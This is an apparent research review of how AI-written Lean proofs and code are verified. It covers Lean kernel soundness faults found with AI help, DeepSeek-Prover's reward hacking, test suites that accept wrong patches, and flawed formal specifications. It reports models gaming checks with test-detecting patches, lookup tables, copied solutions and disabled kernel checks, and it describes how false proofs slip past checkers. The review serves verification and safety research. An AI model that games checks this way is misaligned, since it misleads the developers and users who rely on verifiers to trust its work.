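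- A function in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, miscalculated how much memory to reserve when a program asked for an enormous amount. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The author reported it, and a developer proposed a repair.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers trusted the file size stated there, and could run out of memory and crash. It needed a check of that number against the real size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

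The fuzzing is strong evidence that the library is hard to crash, but only modest evidence for the correctness theorem, which needs little support from testing. Fuzzing of this kind looks for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system already excludes most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about compression. The agent, which did not know the code had been verified, attributed the result to the type system.

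Sorted by place, the faults look like this:

| System | Code with a proof | Specification or model | Unproved code and trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 144 faults, which the proof itself brought to light | No account of timing | Leaks through the processor |
| CompCert | None in the proved passes | A size limit missing from the processor model | Front end |
| Three distributed systems | None in the protocols | 3 | 11 in connecting code, 2 in verification tools |
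| lean-zip | No memory faults | | Archive reader, Lean's runtime |

The pattern is about as consistent as evidence of this kind gets, and it supports output assurance for whatever the theorem covers. Testers can also use it to decide where to look. The sample makes verification look a little better than it is, because these are celebrated projects by expert teams. The specification column probably has too few entries, because fuzzers can detect a crash but not a theorem that omits something its author meant to include. Audits of specifications look for such omissions directly.

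### Why one bad proof is enough

The proof checker worked correctly in all these cases. Checkers can also fail, with much worse consequences than a bug in one program.

People write Lean proofs in a convenient high-level language. The front end, a large body of software, translates these into fully explicit proofs, which the kernel checks against a short list of logical rules. A mistake in the front end normally does no harm, since the kernel rejects the resulting faulty proof. The kernel exists so that people need to trust only the few thousand lines of code that check proofs, not the hundreds of thousands that search for them.

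If a fault in the kernel lets through a proof of a single contradiction, every statement becomes provable. Suppose the kernel accepts $0=1$. Multiplying both sides by $n$ gives $0=n$ for every number $n$, so every list has length 0 and is empty. A program that always returns an empty list then sorts every list correctly. More generally, if $P$ and not-$P$ are both theorems, then "$P$ or $Q$" is a theorem for any $Q$ because $P$ is one, and $Q$ follows because not-$P$ rules out $P$. Logicians write the contradiction as False, and people who attack a proof checker look for "a proof of False".

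Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in "Coq Coq Correct!" (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, concedes in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that it has had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". For decades these bugs mattered little, because people who used proof assistants wanted their theorems to be true and were very unlikely to stumble on a contradiction that required a carefully malformed definition. An AI system under pressure to get proofs accepted may try millions of odd constructions, which would make it more likely to find one.

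### The DeepSeek prover, 2025

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model trained by reinforcement learning with Lean as the verifier. The smaller of its two versions appeared to solve 13 university competition problems that the much larger one could not, and DeepSeek's paper presented this as a skill the model had discovered in training. Lean users then found invalid proofs. In certain circumstances, Lean's front end dropped an unfinished theorem without reporting an error. The theorem never reached Lean's kernel, so the kernel did not accept anything false, but the training program counted the attempt as a success because there was no error message.

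In *A better Lean checker*, posted on the Lean community's forum that May, Rute (2025) drew two lessons from the case. First, ordinary proof commands alone could get a bad proof past the kernel, which people had believed took deliberate trickery, with special code placed ahead of the theorem. Second, many people said DeepSeek should have used a tool that runs finished proofs through the kernel a second time, but that would not have been enough, because the tool did not check that the promised theorem was there. He asked for an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a separately written statement of the theorem. Comparator, which the Lean manual now recommends for untrusted proofs, does this.

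Rute called the episode reward hacking, with no devious plan behind it. Others in the discussion disagreed about how much harm it had done. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, said it wasn't clear whether DeepSeek only had some wrong results to withdraw or whether the training had made the model worse. The developer of SafeVerify, an unofficial checking tool, answered that the model was worse because it now sometimes gave an invalid proof where better feedback could have taught it a valid one. The developer added that the model had probably learned to repeat the trick in similar situations.

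### Kernel faults, March to September 2026

The following year, people began deliberately using AI to look for bugs in proof checkers. In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. If all seven were critical, that was as many critical bugs as people used to find in seven years.

In July, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered that Lean's kernel would accept a certain kind of definition containing an undefined variable. Lean (2026) released a fix on July 22. To exploit the bug, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram (code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file) in the same process as the kernel. Such an attacker already had cruder ways to cheat, and Comparator users were safe.

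Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, which both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. Nobody has proved it in nearly a century, though computers have confirmed it for an immense range of numbers. Kumar did not intend the disproof as a serious claim. He used the fault as a prank to launch his company, which builds on a rival checker.

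skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what had gone wrong. When the kernel processed one elaborate kind of data type, it built a simplified helper definition, and some of the type's parameters dropped out of the helper before anything had checked them. Kiran Gopinathan boiled the disproof down to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers posted a repair an hour after his report. nanoda did check the parameters that Lean's kernel missed. But it had an unrelated fault, a name that it failed to verify in another kind of expression, and Kumar's proof made use of both. Someone else had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project had repaired it, about a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was coincidental but could not exclude that the model had seen the report.

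Comparator gave no protection this time, as Lean's developers acknowledged, because the malformed definition survived in the exported proof that Comparator passes to the kernel. The developers then searched the kernel for more faults. The Lean release of August 10 contained twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed confirmed soundness faults, including the two from July, and two of these five faults could have got past Comparator.

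Later that month Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to a proof of False, which he had found using the company's internal models. Lean published the repairs on August 21. That brings the total to eight soundness faults repaired in a month. The table sets out the five whose discoverers the developers named:

| Repair released | Kind of fault | Repair | What else would have caught it |
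|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Definitions could contain undefined variables | The kernel rejects them | Comparator |
| July 28 | Some parameters of nested data types went unchecked | The kernel checks them | nanoda, in its latest version only |
| August 21 | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier questions | The kernel stores each answer separately | nanoda |
| August 21 | A test returned "no" for malformed expressions that it should have refused | The kernel refuses them | Probably lean4lean, another checker; not nanoda |
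| August 21 | A counter used in managing memory could overflow | The counter stops at its limit | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The last row shows that the trusted base includes low-level code as well as the kernel's logic. The logic was correct, but the kernel is a program that shares its memory management with the rest of Lean. The same release required a newer version of GMP, a standard library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to wrong conclusions.

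Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a further gap, which the security company found while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. A function that extracts part of a text gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean lets users settle a step of a proof by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. With that option, the mismatch was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions did show the extra one. The developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the mismatch five days after the report.

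### Hunting for faults and stumbling on them

Only one of these incidents, DeepSeek's, was clearly a model cheating in training. Nobody asked the model to look for faults in Lean, and nobody at the company noticed at first that it had found one. Hulin, Trail of Bits and the people who examined Rocq were checking software for errors, and they reported what they found. Kumar's disproof was a deliberate demonstration. As a group, the incidents are evidence that models have become good at finding such faults, rather than that models cheat. A model would need this skill to cheat a proof checker that had survived years of human scrutiny.

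It is unclear whether OpenAI found all the faults in its three reports through a planned search. The notes to Lean's September release attribute the reports to "AI adversarial testing", and after Selsam reported the fault in the equality test, an OpenAI agent constructed two separate exploits from it, which suggests the search was deliberate. But some researchers have asked whether any of the faults turned up when a model in training earned reward for a false theorem, and the release notes do not settle the question. If any did, a model would already have been rewarded for dishonest work that Lean's kernel accepted, which matters for the debate about dispositions.

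The developers also note that all three faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from a source they don't trust, but not to a team that writes its own. This record therefore gives no reason to doubt the large libraries of mathematics that people have built in Lean, but it weakens the claim that one can trust a checked proof without trusting its author. Before these faults were found, a false proof written to exploit the kernel could have passed the recommended check.

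### More than one checker

The main defence is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Lean's kernels include the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself, and Lean runs a website where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a fault, so comparing them also reveals errors. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, with a Lean proof several hundred thousand lines long. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the community had checked the proof with checkers they built themselves, and that it passed. Mathematicians still dispute whether the theorem it proves is the one the problem asks for.

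Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for confidence in using more than one kernel, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The summer's faults support that only in part. nanoda would have stopped two of OpenAI's three, but it shared the official kernel's mistake in the third. lean4lean had the fault behind the Collatz disproof because its code for the data types in question was ported from the official kernel. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules, sometimes by reading each other's work, tend to make mistakes in the same places. Kumar's proof also shows that an attacker who can find faults in each kernel does not need a shared fault. A second kernel still makes an attack considerably harder, since the attacker has to find two faults that a single proof can exploit before either is repaired.

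A verified kernel, meaning a proof checker that has been proved in a proof assistant to follow the rules of its logic, would go further. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote and his company uses, has such a proof down to the machine code, though its logic is simpler than Lean's. Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for a large part of Coq. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof for lean4lean, but the parts they have yet to finish include the nested data types that caused the trouble in July. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a verified kernel still depends on the assumption that its rules are sound. That seems the safest assumption in the chain, because the Lean developers called July's bug an error in the implementation rather than a flaw in the theory, and the other faults were also mistakes in programs.

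Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has started on an alternative that takes less work. His tool translates complicated data types into simpler ones and validates the result, so that less depends on the kernel's most intricate code. It caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built.

These defences protect published theorems better than they protect training. In the discussion Rute started, Bailey pointed out that replaying everything a proof depends on takes a lot of time and computing power. He thought it suitable for checking claims of high-profile results but not for a training loop. A developer who checks millions of attempts will be tempted to use one fast kernel and save the thorough check for results worth announcing. The model could then still be rewarded for false theorems during training, even though the announced ones would be safe. Developers could thoroughly recheck a random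 sample of the accepted proofs, which takes little computing power and would expose any trick that had become common.

### A bet on 48 hours

Later in 2026 two specialists bet $256, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether a flawed AI proof will get past human experts. One of them has worked for about eight years in formal methods and also in computer security. The other writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library. For the security specialist to win, all of the following has to happen within a year:

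1. Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts attention, for instance by claiming an important result.
2. The proof passes Comparator.
3. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
4. It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a fault in Lean or because the theorem subtly fails to say what it should.

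Both expect more soundness faults and expect models to exploit them, but they disagree about how long a cheat can stay hidden from people who are looking for it.

The security specialist argues that companies are under heavy commercial pressure to train models on tasks a machine can check, that formal proof is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. A model that had learned to defeat both the kernel and the company's monitors could probably fool many people as well. Contests for writing obscure code show how hard code can be to read, and reviewers who rely on language models must account for text written to mislead those models. The specialist also cites attacks that exploit the physics of memory chips, which nobody had thought to rule out, as a reason for humility about any claim of security.

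The metaprogrammer replies that a cheat has to stay hidden under many kinds of inspection at once. Lean users can examine a proof at every stage, from the source text to the finished logical expression, and a trick that is hidden at one stage usually shows up at another. For example, anyone who wrote out the malformed data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source got an immediate error. Serious tampering requires commands distinctive enough that a text search often finds them. A proof that has passed Comparator exists as an inert file of definitions and expressions, which investigators can take apart without running any of the attacker's code. The metaprogrammer worries most about size, because a small exploit in a small proof is easy to find, but a model can write a hundred million lines. According to Hindustan Times, a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which an Anthropic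 researcher found with Claude's help, already runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

The Collatz case slightly favours the metaprogrammer's side of the bet, because people who reviewed the disproof, and Claude when asked to review it, could tell that it was cheating. But anyone would suspect a short refutation of a famous conjecture that most mathematicians believe, and it still took three days after publication for a report to isolate the fault. A false proof of something experts already think is true would arouse less suspicion. The security specialist could also be right about the danger and easily lose the bet, because its terms are demanding. The specialist loses if nobody publishes a suitable proof within the year, or if the cheating stays inside a company's training runs.

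### Faults that nobody has found

The bet also leaves out any flawed proof that fools everyone for good, since somebody has to discover a flaw before anyone can say how long it took to find. The case histories are limited in the same way because they include only faults that somebody caught. The faults that matter most for safety, which a capable system might find and keep using, are the least likely to appear in them.

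A rising number of reports is therefore ambiguous. Eight soundness faults in a month could mean that Lean's kernel is full of them, or that people with new tools were clearing out a backlog that is now nearly gone. One can do a little better by comparing searches. If two independent teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, of which $m$ are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

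Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other eight, with four in common. The estimated total is then 20, of which the teams have found 14. A large overlap suggests that few faults are left. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low, and a stronger model may find a kind of fault that neither team could. In July, Kumar's proof exploited a fault in nanoda that someone else had reported independently. This overlap is encouraging unless, as Breitner suggested, it arose because similar models had become able to find that kind of bug at the same time.

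Selection also works in the other direction, because people write up a fault more readily than a fruitless search. The fuzzing of lean-zip, for example, became known under a title about the bug, although its most striking result was 105 million runs without a memory fault in the library's own code. Developers could reduce both distortions by publishing every search for faults in their checkers, whether or not it found anything, along with the computing power and models used. AI companies could also publish how often a model in training earned reward for a proof that a second kernel rejects, which outsiders cannot measure.

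## Audits of test suites and formal specifications

Proof checkers are the strongest verifiers in common use. Most AI-written code only has to pass a weaker check, usually tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Much of what we know about the quality of such tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task starts from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds if its version passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. AI developers also train models on similar tasks and reward them for passing similar tests.

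If such tests accept wrong code, a gatekeeper lets it through and training rewards it. If they reject correct code, nothing harmful gets through, but good work is wasted and a model in training gets no reward for doing the job properly.

### Tests that accept wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often tests accept wrong code, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches it proposed, 25 passed the tests, and these came from 14 of the tasks.

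Some of those patches were not wrong, however. On three of the tasks, the only "cheats" that passed were copies of the real fix. For the other tasks, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the real fix. Of the 20 remaining patches, 18 behaved differently on at least one input. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent, whose tests accept a patch that differs from the real fix. (The paper's first version lacked this comparison and gave higher figures. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an experiment on training with such tests, quotes them as 25 to 28.5 percent.)

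One of the cheats changed its behaviour only when it detected that one of two particular test functions was running. Another applied a security setting only to the file names that appear in the test.

The result depends heavily on who attacks the tests and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Differs from the real fix on some input | Differs on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
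| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, real fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because two good fixes may differ on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. The bottom row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the real fix. The tests were the same in every row, so a test suite that is adequate for one model can be poor for a stronger one. The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that Rajan could assess accepted a wrong patch.

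To study what models normally submit, rather than what an attack could get past the tests, Rajan used 5,016 records of an AI agent's work that researchers had used to train a coding model. They had kept each record because the agent's patch passed the tests. In a sample of 873, 19.4 percent of the patches behaved differently from the real fix on a case the bug report described. A reviewing model judged about a third of those to be wrong, or 6.9 percent of the sample, and considered most of the rest harmless. One of the wrong patches left a login component without its check for an encrypted connection. The same method gave 5.4 percent for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3 percent for a set that NVIDIA released. Models made all of these judgments, without any human labels.

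So tests let through a few percent of wrong patches when a model is trying to solve the problem, but an attacker can get wrong code past them on a much larger share of tasks. Passing a test suite is decent evidence that code is correct if its producer was trying to solve the problem, but weak evidence if the producer was only trying to pass. Ordinary tests therefore don't make the producer's motives irrelevant, which output assurance was supposed to do.

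### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI looked for the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. In its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives that function another name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

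One would expect to find bad tests in these tasks, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, which means that at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks have bad tests.

A gatekeeper that uses such tests is safe but inconvenient. In training, the tests may do more harm, because a model that can't pass by solving the stated problem can still pass by knowing the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Rewarding a model only when it already knows the answer doesn't teach it to solve problems, and may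 teach it to guess what the tests require.

### Repairing a test suite

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 percent to be broken. Most of these had overly strict tests, or instructions that were misleading or incomplete. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1 percent of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

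The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or retired 480 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also describes changes to every task. The verifier now undoes any edits to the tests before running them, whereas previously the maintainers had only told models not to edit them. The maintainers also cut off internet access, because one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351.

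Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23. One of these patches consisted of a table with the 16 queries that the tests used. The 23 percent rate is well above OpenAI's 4 to 9 percent for the unrepaired version, although the two audits used different samples and definitions. Rajan probably found more flaws because he used a model to try to break the tests, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read the tests and looked at models' attempts, and a flaw in a test suite is hard to see until somebody has written a wrong program that passes.

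Tests added to block cheats can also reject correct code. When Rajan had a model write such tests, 61.9 percent of those that gave a clear result failed on the real fix. A model acting as judge classified 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later kept a new test only if the real fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it, which produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data. Repair is therefore possible, but it requires a known correct solution, which benchmarks have but new software usually lacks.

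### Larger programs and the same number of tests

The tasks above mostly involve small changes to existing code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 whole programs, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see one set of tests, which tried each feature separately. A hidden set tried the features in combination, as a user would, without adding any requirement. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping one at a time, and the hidden ones a query that does both. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

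$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates widened as programs grew. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs had small gaps. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

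Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But a programmer who honestly builds each feature and makes a mistake connecting them also produces a gap. The benchmark's design may also explain part of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, but the long tasks' reference programs are nine times as large, so coverage falls from roughly ten tests per thousand lines to one. Developers who let test coverage thin out this way should expect to learn less and less from passing tests, whether or not their model cheats.

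### Scoring code that comes with a proof

A formal specification avoids the problem of coverage because a proof applies to every input. The setup still has to be sound. One of Rajan's attacks, for example, passed a Lean task by turning off the kernel's check. If the setup is sound, whether the code is right depends on the specification.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models a finished specification and asked for a program and a proof. A model solved a task if the proof checker accepted its file and a script found none of the known tricks, such as a command to assume whatever needs proving. Models generally had five attempts and saw the error messages in between. The share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved was 82 percent in Dafny and 44 percent in Verus, which both find much of a proof automatically, and 27 percent in Lean. Bursuc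 and colleagues then read a random sample of successes. In about 9 percent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent an AI had translated it badly from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid but proved something other than what the task's author had in mind.

Two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, also make the model write the specification from a description in English. VERINA checks whether the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification, by automatic proof if possible and otherwise by testing. CLEVER requires a machine-checked proof of equivalence, and the model must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

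In 2025, the best systems completed all of this for 1 of CLEVER's 161 tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised that to 59 with newer models working as agents, and found that much of the remaining difficulty came from flaws in CLEVER itself. The reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the tasks, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Newer results for VERINA are harder to compare. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, and their nine models together solved 25.4 percent of its 189 tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses that figure as the baseline for newer models.

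Experts wrote CLEVER's references by hand, for short functions, and half of them had errors. The authors had misread the English description in 21 tasks, and in 15 they had written "and" where "if" was needed. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. The correct and incorrect versions are

$$x\neq[\,]\Rightarrow f(x)=\max x \qquad\text{and}\qquad x\neq[\,]\wedge f(x)=\max x.$$

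The incorrect version is false for the empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it. A prover will at least get stuck on a specification like that, but it won't get stuck on one just because it is too weak. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's references, and 34 of those proofs used a reference that the audit had found to be flawed.

### Testing whether a specification means what it should

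An obvious check is to look for conditions that are too easy to satisfy, like the sorting specification that the empty-list program met, or impossible to satisfy. CLEVER's scoring did not look for impossible ones. Its equivalence theorem has the form

$$\forall f:\ \bigl(\forall x\ P(f,x)\bigr)\leftrightarrow\bigl(\forall x\ Q(f,x)\bigr),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two specifications. If no program satisfies either, both sides are false for every $f$ and the theorem is true, even if $P$ is about sorting and $Q$ about prime numbers. Sosso and colleagues found two such empty successes. They suggest requiring a sample program that meets each specification, or comparing $P$ and $Q$ input by input.

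*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes in its own scoring that failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists. Even if they do differ, both may be reasonable. In 13 of CLEVER's tasks, the English description had more than one sensible reading, and the agents never found the one that the reference used.

Round-trip translation can check a formal specification without a reference specification. One model translates the English description into a formal specification, another translates that back into English, and somebody compares the two descriptions. "Clover: Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation" (2023), by Chuyue Sun and colleagues, extends this to a loop between code, description and specification that accepts a program only if all three agree. The method catches slips like the misplaced "and", but it works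 less well on omissions. A sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order comes back as "returns an ordered list", which sounds like a description of sorting. Two models with similar training may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

Deliberately altered programs or outputs are better at exposing omissions. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes VeriContest, a Rust benchmark that grades a specification on whether it accepts a set of correct cases and rejects a set of corrupted ones. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], the sorting specification should accept [1, 1, 2, 3] and reject [1, 2, 3]. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts both, so it fails.

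The same method works on programs that grade scientific results. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them by scaling, adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted them. Five of the graders accepted a clearly wrong output, and one of them still gave full marks after Rajan had replaced every location in a table of results with "not a number". An AI agent had earlier tried to cheat the graders for up to an hour per task and failed every time. Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can miss a grader whose checks are simply too loose. Altered outputs can expose such a grader, but they reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to introduce.

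### A valid proof of an easier problem

Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the trusted statements that Comparator relies on. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion opened by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow pointed out that such a statement is easier to settle for a famous conjecture than for a lemma in a new paper. Many people can scrutinize the conjecture's statement once and reuse it, whereas an ordinary referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean version of a new lemma means the same as the printed one.

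Even a faithful translation can prove the wrong thing if the original is off. In late 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Problem 124 on a website that collects the open problems of Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, that satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i-1}\ge 1.$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$. The question is whether one can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of these numbers, using each power at most once.

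The website's version allowed the power $d^0=1$, which makes the problem easy. Let $x$ be the next power when all the powers are sorted by size. For each $d$, the powers of $d$ smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$, so all the smaller powers together add up to at least $x-1$. If the powers so far can make every number up to some total $S\ge x-1$, then adding $x$ extends this to every number up to $S+x$. Since the process starts with 1, it reaches every number.

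In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the powers start at $d^1$ or higher and the numbers $d_i$ have no common factor. Without the zeroth powers, which all equal 1, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot add up to 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the argument fails at the start. That version was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared. Later statements of the problem had evidently dropped the restriction, and the omission carried over to the website and the Lean file.

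Nobody cheated, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof. Comparator would have accepted it too. People found the discrepancy by checking the old papers and noticing that the proof was suspiciously short. A long, difficult proof of a slightly wrong statement would give them less reason to check the statement, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is harder to settle.

### How much work has a specification, and who writes it

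Bursuc and colleagues say that people formally verify only "a tiny fraction" of all software because verification takes much more labour than programming, but they give no number. Their tasks mostly need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the success rates above are weak evidence about large systems. Tests are far more common, but the SWE-bench audits found that programmers often write them to confirm one change rather than to define what any correct solution must do. Most advice, planning and writing has neither tests nor a specification.

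AI is making proofs easier to produce. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where models only had to complete the proof, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in little more than a year. On harder problems, models are still worse at writing proofs than code. In VeriContest's first results, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92 percent of the tasks but completed only 14 percent of the proofs. As proofs get easier, more of the remaining work will be specifying what to prove.

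AI can also write specifications, perhaps better than people. The agents in the CLEVER audit wrote specifications that they considered reasonable for 87 to 99 percent of the tasks, compared with about half for the human references. The agents were largely judging their own work, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's output. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) had models write both the specification and the code for 400 problems in four languages, and found that checking the code only against the model's own specification can miss failures. If the model misreads the request, the mistake ends up in both, and the proof shows only that the code matches the specification.

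This reduces the trust problem only if a person can read the specification more easily than the code. Otherwise it just moves the problem. For sorting, a reader can check two short conditions instead of a program of any length. The reader is spared much less with seL4, whose abstract specification runs to about 4,900 lines, against 8,700 lines of C. If nobody reads the specification, a model could get bad code accepted by writing a weak one and validly proving that the code meets it. A buyer can make that harder by having someone else prepare a list of faulty programs and rejecting any specification that one of them satisfies.

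## Controlled training experiments with strong and weak verifiers

The audits found tests and specifications that accept wrong work, but they do not show what a model learns when developers train it against such flawed checks. Researchers can study this by training copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the verifier, and scoring the answers with a stricter check not used in the reward. If the reward rises while the strict score stalls or falls, the weak verifier is the likely cause.

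### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

Helff and colleagues gave language models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and lists which trains go east. The model has to find a rule that explains the pattern. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But the answer "train0 goes east" also sorts both trains correctly, so a verifier that checks only the sorting accepts it.

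The researchers tell the two kinds of answer apart by renaming every train and car while leaving the colours and other properties unchanged. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list refers to a train that no longer exists. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it is a shortcut. The method requires only the answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

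| Model | Real rules found, hardest quarter | Accepted lists, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models without it produced none. OpenAI does not publish how it trained these models, so the researchers had to presume which ones had RLVR, which weakens the comparison. It is weaker still because nearly three-quarters of the lists came from GPT-5 nano, and two Olmo 3 models that certainly had RLVR produced none. Olmo 3.1 32B allows a better comparison, since it had the same training as Olmo 3 32B but more reinforcement learning. That comparison also supports attributing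 the lists to RLVR, though it rests on only 13 lists in 1,000 puzzles.

More than nine in ten lists came from the harder half of the puzzles, and GPT-5 mini wrote more lists when it reasoned for longer. On the harder half, going from low to high effort added 82 lists, but it also added about 210 real rules. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule that named each car, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, or that one". Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign of concealment, but the puzzle asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required form.

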